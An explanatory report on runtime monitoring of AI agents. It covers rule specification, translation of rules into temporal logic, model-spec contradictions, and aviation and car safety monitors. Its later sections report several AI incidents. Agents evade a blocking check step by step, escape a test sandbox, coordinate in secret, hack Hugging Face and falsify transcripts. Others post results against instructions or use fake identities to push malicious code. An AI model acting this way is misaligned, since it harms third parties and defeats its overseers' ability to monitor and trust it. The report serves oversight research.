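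Suppose the refund agent pays $40 to a customer who passed the identity check and sent back a jacket. A month later, the shop learns that he wears everything once and returns it, and the manager says the agent should have refused. If the agent had refused and the customer had complained publicly, the manager could have said it should have paid. Without a rule, people could justify either an alarm or silence afterwards in both cases, so the monitor would be neither right nor wrong, and its detection and false-alarm rates would be meaningless.

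Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time, not by how it turned out. By the same standard, reviewers can fairly count failures that break no written rule if they judge each run on the information available during it, preferably without knowing the outcome. Harm alone is a poor guide because a sound system may cause harm by accident and a faulty one may cause none. For example, an agent that pays without an identity check has broken rule 1 even if it pays the right person.

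Großmann also argues that alignment with human values in general is not well defined, since values differ between people and change over time, sometimes because of AI systems themselves. This is a good argument against a monitor for "acts as people would wish", but a much weaker one against a monitor for rule 1. Großmann accepts that people can state the target explicitly for a narrow task, for example by restricting an agent to approved actions. A partial specification therefore supports a partial guarantee. With a complete trace, the shop's monitor can confirm that no payment came before an identity check, but not that the agent paid the right sum or should have paid at all.

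A guarantee of this kind may not be worth much by itself, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, therefore measures success by the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. It describes one study on the τ-bench customer-service tasks in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left this share below 5% in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that only this study supports the finding. Soteria's much better results on airline and retail tasks suggest that a monitor needn't have this effect, at least if the agent learns why a call was blocked and what remains of its plan.

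### Five levels of rules for one request

Specifications differ in how much they require of the planner. Suppose a customer sends back a $40 jacket and writes, "The zip is broken. Can you sort this out before my trip next week?" Each row of the table adds a kind of rule and describes a run that follows every rule in the rows above, so only the new rule or a person would catch it.

| Level | Rule | Failure it newly exposes | What the monitor needs |
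|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Refunds go only to the card that paid for the order. | The agent pays into a bank account named in the message. | A record of every payment and its destination |
| Order of actions | No payment before an identity check. | The agent pays the right card and checks the identity afterwards. | Memory of earlier events |
| Duties with deadlines | The agent pays or refuses within two days. | The agent checks the identity and then does nothing. | A clock |
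| Conditions on results | The refund equals the price of the returned item. | The agent pays $60 on time. | A source outside the agent, such as the warehouse scan |
| The user's intent | The agent does what the customer wants. | The agent pays $40 on time, but the customer wanted a jacket with a working zip. | An interpretation of the message |

A monitor for the first four levels can be a simple deterministic program if it receives the right events. At the fifth level, a person or program has to interpret what the customer wrote, and two careful readers may disagree about what it means.

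The shop can often convert part of the customer's intent into a lower-level rule. For instance, it could add two buttons to the chat, "refund" and "replacement", and forbid the agent to pay until the customer has pressed "refund". This is a rule about the order of actions, so an automaton can check it. It adds a step for the customer, and it won't help a customer who wanted the old jacket repaired.

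### What programmers' own checks caught

People differ greatly in how well they turn even clear requirements into checks. For *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha and colleagues hired 24 computer science graduate students to add checks to programs with known faults. Working alone, each student first wrote checks from the requirements of an aerospace application, without seeing any code, and then added checks to an existing program for it. The researchers ran the modified programs and compared the checks with voting, in which several independently written programs do the same calculation and the majority answer is used.

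Some programmers' checks were far more effective than others'. Some checks were in the wrong place and missed errors they could otherwise have caught. Many others reported errors that did not exist, so the programmers had introduced new faults along with their checks. Combining checks based on the requirements with checks based on the code was generally more effective than using only those based on the requirements.

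The checks also found faults that voting among 28 versions of the program had missed across a million random inputs. Leveson and colleagues attributed this to the checks' access to the program's internal state, since voting compares only final results.

The refund shop is in the weaker of the two positions tested because its planner is opaque, so the checks must come from the requirements. However, its monitor receives every tool call, not just the final reply, which gives it some of the advantage that the self-checks had over voting. The differences between programmers are a reason to have several people write rules separately and compare them. The experiment used students and a single application, so it is mainly useful for showing which mistakes to expect.

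### From sentences to formulas

Once the shop has its rules in plain English, somebody has to translate them into a form a program can check. Language models can do this quickly, and researchers have measured how often the translations keep the rules' meaning. If a translation breaks the grammar of the logic, software rejects it. A more dangerous error is a valid formula that expresses a different rule.

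*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *LTLGuard* (2026) tested translation into temporal logic and counted a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the expected one. They used different test sets, so results in the table can be compared within each study but not between the two.

| Study | Translator | Valid grammar | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
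| *NeuroNL2LTL* | The study's own system | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-Nemo-12B, a small open model, by itself | 51.4% | 31.4% |
| *LTLGuard* | The same model, with grammar constraints and relevant examples | 92.8% | 67.1% |

In the NeuroNL2LTL test, 86.2% of the system's formulas passed automatic checks that they were grammatical, possible to satisfy and not trivial, but at least two-thirds of those that passed had the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues report a similar problem with PDDL, a language for describing planning tasks. On one benchmark, language models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions correctly.

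These figures may understate what current models can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that recent models, given only a few examples, translated most of its requirements perfectly or almost perfectly. The models repeatedly failed on a few requirements, which were not always the ones that people had rated hard. They usually succeeded when a sentence broke down clearly into a trigger, a response and the period during which the rule applied.

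*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found a similar pattern. Success fell as the correct formula grew longer, as it nested temporal operators such as "always" and "until" more deeply, and as the equivalent automaton needed more states. The length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect. So a short rule with an "unless" inside an "until" may be riskier to translate than a wordy version of rule 1.

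One typical error was to write an "if … then" the wrong way round. Let "checked" be true from the identity check onwards. Rule 1 and its reversal are then

- always (payment → checked), and
- always (checked → payment).

The second formula accepts an agent that pays a stranger and never checks anyone's identity, because "checked" is never true. It also rejects every correct run that includes an identity check, because the check is not a payment. A monitor built from this formula would run without software errors but give the wrong verdict in both cases.

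Even a correct formula can fail if its terms refer to the wrong events. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that existing systems rely on someone having already replaced concrete phrases with symbols, and that they lack accurate ways of matching words to events. In a shop, for example, a system would have to decide whether "payment" includes vouchers. Real policies may be harder to interpret than the sentences in the paper's benchmark, which were generated from only 43 templates.

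The benchmark also supplies example traces with its formulas, and a shop could do the same for its rules. One sound run and one violation would expose the reversed version of rule 1. Subtler errors need more carefully chosen examples. When VIGIL's language model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about calendar changes, only a run with a single harmless change could reveal the mistake. But the shop can do this testing before the agent starts work.

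### Contradictions in a published specification

Developers of language models write specifications much longer than the shop's five rules. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec* and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and both companies revise these documents frequently. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) searches the *Model Spec* for contradictions. The paper splits the *Model Spec* into 405 rules, each with a precondition P that determines when the rule applies and a postcondition Q that states what the model must then do.

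The document ranks its sections by authority, so if two rules of different rank conflict, the higher one wins. Xie and colleagues therefore call two rules inconsistent only if they have equal rank and there is a possible situation s in which

- both P₁(s) and P₂(s) hold, and
- no response satisfies both Q₁(s) and Q₂(s), even after allowing for the examples and exceptions in the surrounding text.

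For example, one rule requires the model to leave unchanged any part of a text that the user didn't ask it to change. Another requires that code meant for use should normally run without syntax errors. Suppose a user submits code containing a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back. If the model corrects the error, it breaks the first rule. If it doesn't, it returns code that won't run.

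The 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs, so the researchers sorted related rules into 32 groups and had a language model search each group for conflicts. The model had to describe a concrete situation for every conflict it reported. It found 13 possible conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began internal discussions. The search could miss conflicts between rules in different groups, so there may be more.

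Xie and colleagues kept the rules in English because, they argue, translation into logic tends to lose defaults, exceptions and the differences between "may", "should" and "must". For instance, a default might tell the model to be brief unless the user wants detail, but a formula that requires brevity would prohibit detailed answers even when the user wants them.

A contradiction between two rules in a specification is worse for a monitor than a gap. A monitor that enforces both rules will raise an alarm whatever the planner does, so retraining the planner can't fix the problem. If the monitor can also block actions, the planner will have no permitted response.

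### Gaps, and judges who read the same rule differently

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for problems in specifications by observing how models behave. They generated requests that force a choice between two reasonable values, such as completing the task as asked and serving the user's business interests. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs. Twelve models from four developers answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of some 300,000 requests.

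Three language models then judged whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's specification. The table gives the majority verdict, counting an answer as a failure if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Scenarios | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among the five | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so these failure rates do not describe ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues suspect that when all five models fail, the specification is often at fault, and they found examples of contradictory and ambiguous principles among those cases. Xie and colleagues object that disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of flaws in a specification. Models may differ because of their training or ability, and if they all resolve a contradiction in the same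 way, comparing their responses will not reveal it.

The judges' disagreements may matter more to someone designing a monitor. Each pair of judges agreed on only about 70% of verdicts, even though all three had the complete specification. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The method of combining their verdicts therefore had a large effect on the measured failure rate. In the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough.

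*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes, as a minimum standard, that a developer's model should follow the developer's own specification when the developer's own model is the judge. If it fails, the developer can't blame an outsider's reading of the rules. But a pass is weaker evidence, because the two models may share a misunderstanding.

### Which clauses a program can check

Xie and colleagues divide a rule into a precondition and a postcondition. This division helps show where a deterministic monitor could work, because the monitor has to determine both whether the rule applies and whether the planner has followed it. The table applies this division to Großmann's example of approved actions and to three subjects that OpenAI's specification covers.

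| Rule | Does it apply here? | Did the planner keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use only approved actions. | It always applies. | A program compares each action with the list. |
| Code meant for use should have no syntax errors. | Somebody must judge what the code is for. | A parser, a program that analyses grammar, can check. |
| When editing text, change only what the user asked to change. | Somebody must recognise the request as an edit. | A program can list the changes, but somebody must judge which ones the user wanted. |
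| Do not give sycophantic reassurance. | Somebody must judge whether the user is seeking reassurance. | Somebody must judge the answer. |

A program can check part of the rule about code, and a company can make the check fully automatic by controlling where the rule applies. If the company's software asks the model only for code that will run immediately, the rule always applies, and a parser can check whether the model followed it. A company can't restrict a general-purpose assistant this way, which is one reason an agent with a narrow job is easier to monitor than a chatbot built on the same model.

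A clause about reassurance will always need a judge. The developer can set the standard in advance by publishing examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, but two judges may apply those examples differently to a new case.

### Deriving monitors from a safety argument

So far, the choice of rules has depended on what people happened to think of. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposes a more systematic source: the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It states what its authors claim about the system, presents their evidence and explains how the evidence supports the claims. Rushby suggests writing its steps as theorems of the form

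A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R.

If assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true, a system with design S will meet requirement R. Engineers can build monitors for R and for any assumptions they can observe.

For the refund shop, R could be that nobody receives more for an item than they paid for it. The design S could be a gate that lets a payment through only if it equals the price of an item the warehouse has scanned. The argument needs at least these assumptions:

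- The scan identifies the item that came back. The shop can check this by weighing parcels.
- The order database contains the price the customer actually paid. The shop can compare it with card receipts.
- Every payment goes through the gate. The shop can compare the gate's log with its bank statement each night.

R can't be proved from this list, because the agent could pay $40 twice for the same scanned jacket. Both payments would pass the gate, and the customer would receive $80. The proof needs another rule, that each scan supports only one payment. Someone listing rules from memory could easily leave this one out, and the omission is easier to notice as a missing step in a proof. The proof doesn't mention the language model, so it still holds if the model is retrained.

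Rushby recommends monitoring the claims in a safety argument instead of the detailed requirements for each piece of software. After long testing, aviation software usually meets its detailed requirements, and serious incidents have come from faulty requirements or false assumptions. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel because of faulty requirements, so a monitor that checked those requirements would not have raised an alarm. Rushby would instead monitor a rule based on what the system is for, such as "the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour". For an opaque planner such as a language model, the simplest requirements are worth monitoring too, because nobody has shown that a language model reliably meets even those.

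A false assumption doesn't always mean something has gone wrong. A payment that bypassed the gate may still have been for the right amount. Rushby therefore suggests a range of responses, from recording the event to starting a repair. The shop might investigate one stray payment but stop the agent if there were ten.

Some assumptions cannot be monitored. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth made a series of wild movements because a unit supplying data to its autopilot had restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure assumed that at most one was faulty. Rushby points out that engineers can't always detect faulty components, so they couldn't simply have added a monitor for this assumption. He suggests an anomaly detector based on the software's behaviour during testing as a further safeguard. That suits aviation software, which engineers test very thoroughly, better than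 it suits a language-model agent, whose correct runs vary widely. Rushby's paper is a proposal and doesn't measure how many failures such monitors would catch.

### Rules that stop sound work

People tend to add rules just after a loss, and each new rule can also block something harmless. An overly strict rule is a defect in the specification, as a missing rule is, and it can be dangerous. On American Airlines Flight 903, a plausibility check blanked the pilots' displays. Rushby cites this as a case where the response to a suspected fault was more hazardous than the fault.

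More often, an over-strict rule causes harm because operators switch the monitor off. Suppose a strict specification would catch 90% of failures but interrupts so many ordinary refunds that staff disable it after three months. If failures occur evenly through the year, it catches 22.5% of them. A looser specification that catches 50%, and that staff leave on all year, would catch more than twice as many, even though it would score lower on a test that measures only detection.

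The shop can find many over-strict rules by running the monitor on past traces that reviewers have judged sound, and then letting it record alarms for a few weeks without blocking anything. If a rule would have stopped a large share of ordinary refunds, the shop can narrow it or add an exception, such as one to rule 1 for customers whose identity an employee has just confirmed by phone.

Exceptions must be written as carefully as rules. If the agent can claim the telephone exception by writing "identified by telephone" in its own notes, it can use the exception for a stranger. The revised rule should accept only a record that the employee creates in a system the agent can't write to. The monitor's trace must then include that record, so making the rule more lenient also requires a new source of data.

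## Records from systems in use

Operators will leave a monitor switched on for years if it seldom interrupts a planner that is working correctly. The US Air Force has used one in its F-16 fighters since 2014, where the planner is a human pilot. Nobody outside the cockpit can read a pilot's intentions, and two pilots, or the same pilot on different days, may fly the same mission differently. A pilot can also lose consciousness in a hard turn.

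### A rule about the ground

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground as the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at once, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to come too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011) argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that any further large reduction in crashes would need a system that also took control.

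The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. According to Air Force Magazine, one of the first pilots saved was making a steep strafing attack when the system pulled him out of the dive a split second before impact. AFRL says that flights into terrain cause 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of them. If both figures are right, it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths, but the 98% is the developer's own claim. Counting a save also requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is easier when the pilot was unconscious than when he may have been about to pull up.

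A count of saves doesn't show how often the system pulled up needlessly. The designers tried to keep needless pull-ups rare by having the system act so late that an alert pilot would already have reacted. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can also override it.

This rule was easy to state for several reasons. Pilots almost never intend to fly a working aircraft into the ground, so violations and failures nearly coincide. The terrain doesn't move, and the map doesn't depend on what the pilot believes. There is also a recovery manoeuvre that works from most positions if it starts in time. Even so, the system took about 30 years to reach the fleet. NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, notes that it worked on a prototype in the mid-1980s, but data storage was not yet good enough for operational aircraft.

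### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a similar rule to cars. The system brakes if the car is closing on the vehicle ahead too fast and the driver hasn't reacted. The evidence is better here because police record crashes of cars with and without the system. Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared their crash rates in 2017. Cars that only warned the driver hit the vehicle in front 27% less often than cars with neither feature, and cars that warned and braked did so 50% less often. Crashes of this kind that caused injuries were 20% and 56% less frequent, respectively. Warnings alone achieved about half the reduction, or less, because they still relied on the driver.

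Pedestrians are harder to detect than the back of a car. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but found no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night. The braking rule is the same in the dark, so the weakness is probably in what the sensors can detect.

False interventions are a problem for these systems. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that they had braked for no apparent reason. That is about one complaint per 6,000 cars, but most drivers probably never report a needless stop, so the true rate of false braking could be far higher.

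### Good parts blamed, and a sound crew overruled

Bad data can make a monitor reject healthy parts of a system. *Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Goodloe and Pike, 2010), a survey for NASA, describes a case from before the launch of Space Shuttle mission STS-124. Four main computers checked one another by voting. A diode failed in a unit that passed sensor readings to all four, and the unit apparently began sending different values to different computers. One computer disagreed with the rest, so they voted it out, and three seconds later they voted out another. A third dropped out when engineers queried the unit.

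The vote removed good computers and never identified the faulty unit. Goodloe and Pike think the designers assumed that computers on a shared connection would always receive the same value. Under that assumption, a computer that disagrees must be at fault. The software worked as its designers intended, so the defect was in the specification.

On Qantas Flight 72, in October 2008, a monitor acted on false data. The Airbus A330's flight computers normally limit the aircraft's movements whatever the pilots command, so they act as a monitor that can overrule the crew. While the aircraft was cruising towards Perth, one of its three air-data units began sending false spikes, some of which indicated that the nose was dangerously high. The computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft dropped 650 feet and later another 400.

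Goodloe and Pike wrote when only a preliminary investigation was available. In its final report in 2011, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the computers' filter for bad data could fail when two spikes from one unit came 1.2 seconds apart. More than 100 people were hurt. The rule against stalling was sensible, and the other two units appear to have been working normally, but the filter let one unit's false readings through.

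### Tempe and San Francisco

In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found faults in the specification, the observation and the response.

The sensors on Uber's self-driving Volvo detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and at each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer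 was driving. The human operator, who was the last safeguard, was looking at her phone.

The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing cause. The pause matters more for the design of monitors because, as with the A340's fuel warning, a measure against false alarms disabled the protection just when it was needed.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. They reported in January 2024 that the car had detected a collision but had misclassified it as a side impact, for which its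 prescribed response was to pull over. One of the car's cameras had a view of the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not track them.

A rule such as "stay still after hitting a person" would not have prevented this, because the software did not register that a person was under the car. The rule "stay still after any collision until someone has checked" needs only a collision signal, which the car did receive. However, it would make cars block traffic after trivial bumps, which is presumably why the designers had them pull over.

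### An agent that kept trying

Records for AI agents are much newer, and most come from the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not covered, and the company paused access.

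In one episode, the user told the model to post its results only to an internal chat, but the model followed the public benchmark's instructions and published them on a website instead. A fixed rule on where the model may post would have detected this breach from that single event. In another episode, the model was trying to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When an automatic check blocked it, it kept trying through steps that each looked acceptable.

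The check in the second episode examined one action at a time. A monitor with memory can catch more by relating actions to earlier ones, as the automaton for rule 1 does with a payment and an earlier identity check. But someone has to know which sequences to forbid, and there are many ways to pursue a forbidden goal. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the whole run so far, looks for signs that the model is evading a restriction, and can pause the session and alert the user. The company doesn't say whether this monitor is deterministic, but judging what a sequence of actions is leading to seems better suited to a language model.

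OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were minor, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rate. One of these misses was a command to stop every process the agent had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out. The planner's non-determinism also weakens the test, because the model did not always attempt the same thing on replay. A run without an alarm might therefore be one in which the model behaved well.

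### Alarms before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A technical report by OpenAI gives most of the dates below. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes how Hugging Face responded.

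| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access. | Other training and testing continued. |
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious network activity. | Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after a shared service had failed. | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July. |
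| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder. | It ended the attack, and on 16 July it disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity. | Staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. |

The first alarm from a security tool came two weeks before the intrusion, and staff correctly identified its source. The alarm therefore gave staff a chance to prevent the attack, which they missed. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner. In the terms used here, these alarms count towards the detection rate but not towards coverage.

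Many of the individual actions were plainly out of bounds, since an agent in a closed test should not be on the internet at all. The scale of the activity was harder to see. At OpenAI's invitation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the episode. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. A monitor that checked each agent's run separately could raise 1,200 alarms without revealing that the agents were working together. To see that, someone has to join the agents' records, as the shop had to join the warehouse's log to the agent's.

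Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they found were small trials, but they could not rule out larger ones that were harder to spot. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, but the investigators could not settle this because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The guarantee for safety properties holds only if the trace is accurate, so something other than the agent's own environment should write the log.

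OpenAI says that its present monitoring, which also reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company already knew about the failure when it made this claim, and it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if staff had again let the test run. The company now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

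The tests were part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible. They made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that the longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to join in. A fixed program could enforce a time limit on each task without having to interpret what the agent was doing.

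### One alert and ten runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

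The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute had no monitor designed to watch the exercise live. It describes only this alert, and it found the rest of the activity by reviewing all 122 sets of records afterwards. Live monitoring seems to have caught about one in ten faulty runs.

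Part of the difficulty was that many of the steps were ordinary. Programmers propose changes to public projects every day, and a message urging a maintainer to accept one is not suspicious by itself. The deception becomes clear only when someone reads the messages together and knows that a single agent wrote them all. These failures also broke no written rule. AISI says it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

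### What standards and products offer

In aviation, a published standard already covers monitors for components that nobody can fully verify. ASTM International, a standards organisation, issued F3269 in 2017. The standard describes a form of runtime assurance for keeping the flight of unmanned aircraft within safe bounds when they contain "complex functions", and a 2021 edition extended it to aircraft in general. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation for the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, gives the commercial motive. If the US aviation regulator accepts the monitors and the architecture around them, a manufacturer could keep changing the complex function without having the whole aircraft recertified.

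This is reasonable if the monitor and the fallback guarantee safety whatever the planner does, as in the proof for the drone. Relying on coverage measured with an earlier planner would be unsafe, because retraining the planner reduced coverage in the driving simulation.

Cofer also questions whether engineers can make the monitor and fallback simpler to verify than the function they guard. In his own demonstration, a neural network used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft was from the centre line of a runway or taxiway. The aircraft only had to stay on the pavement, but to check this the engineers used three separate position monitors, based on satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and more software to choose between them. When they deliberately trained the network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, the monitor intervened to keep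 the aircraft safe. It could slow the aircraft as well as stop it, which gave the estimates time to improve and avoided some needless stops on the runway.

Companies now sell fixed policy layers for agents too. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, describes a gateway that checks each tool call against written policies before it reaches the tool. The policies are in Cedar, a language in which a request is refused unless a policy permits it, and a prohibition always overrides a permission. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, describes lists of actions the agent may take, must ask about or may never take. It warns that rules meant to restrict a command by matching its arguments are fragile.

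Such a layer suits the refund shop's rule that money may go only to the card that paid for the order. Rule 1 takes more work because Cedar decides each request from the data that come with it and keeps no record of earlier requests. The shop would need other software to record that an identity check has taken place and pass that information to Cedar. OpenAI offers a different safeguard in Codex, its programming agent, where a second model, rather than a fixed rule, reviews tool calls that need special permission.

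### Failures that nobody counted

Most of these records cannot yield a detection rate, because nobody knows how many failures went unnoticed. Crash investigations begin only after a crash. The agent incidents came to light through an alarm or a victim, so they exclude any failure that produced neither. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

The organisations involved also decide much of what becomes public. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal starting date but say that virtually all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the two points that matter most for judging a monitor, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards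 and the quality of its own investigation. They stand by their conclusions but say that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions about the text. In late July, just before this investigation began, METR called for independent inquiries that would also cover the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says such inquiries could take weeks or months.

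The cases are also few and unusual. Both hacking incidents happened in tests with normal safeguards deliberately removed, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often an agent that handles refunds would fail. The incidents are not isolated, however. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

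A company can get better evidence about its own monitor by having employees read a random sample of the runs the monitor didn't flag. Suppose that in 100,000 runs the monitor correctly flags 500 failures and raises no false alarms. Employees read 300 of the remaining runs and find three more failures. That suggests the monitor missed about 1,000 failures and caught about one-third of the total. With only three failures in the sample, the true detection rate could be from about 15% to 71%, so employees would need to read several thousand runs to narrow that range substantially.
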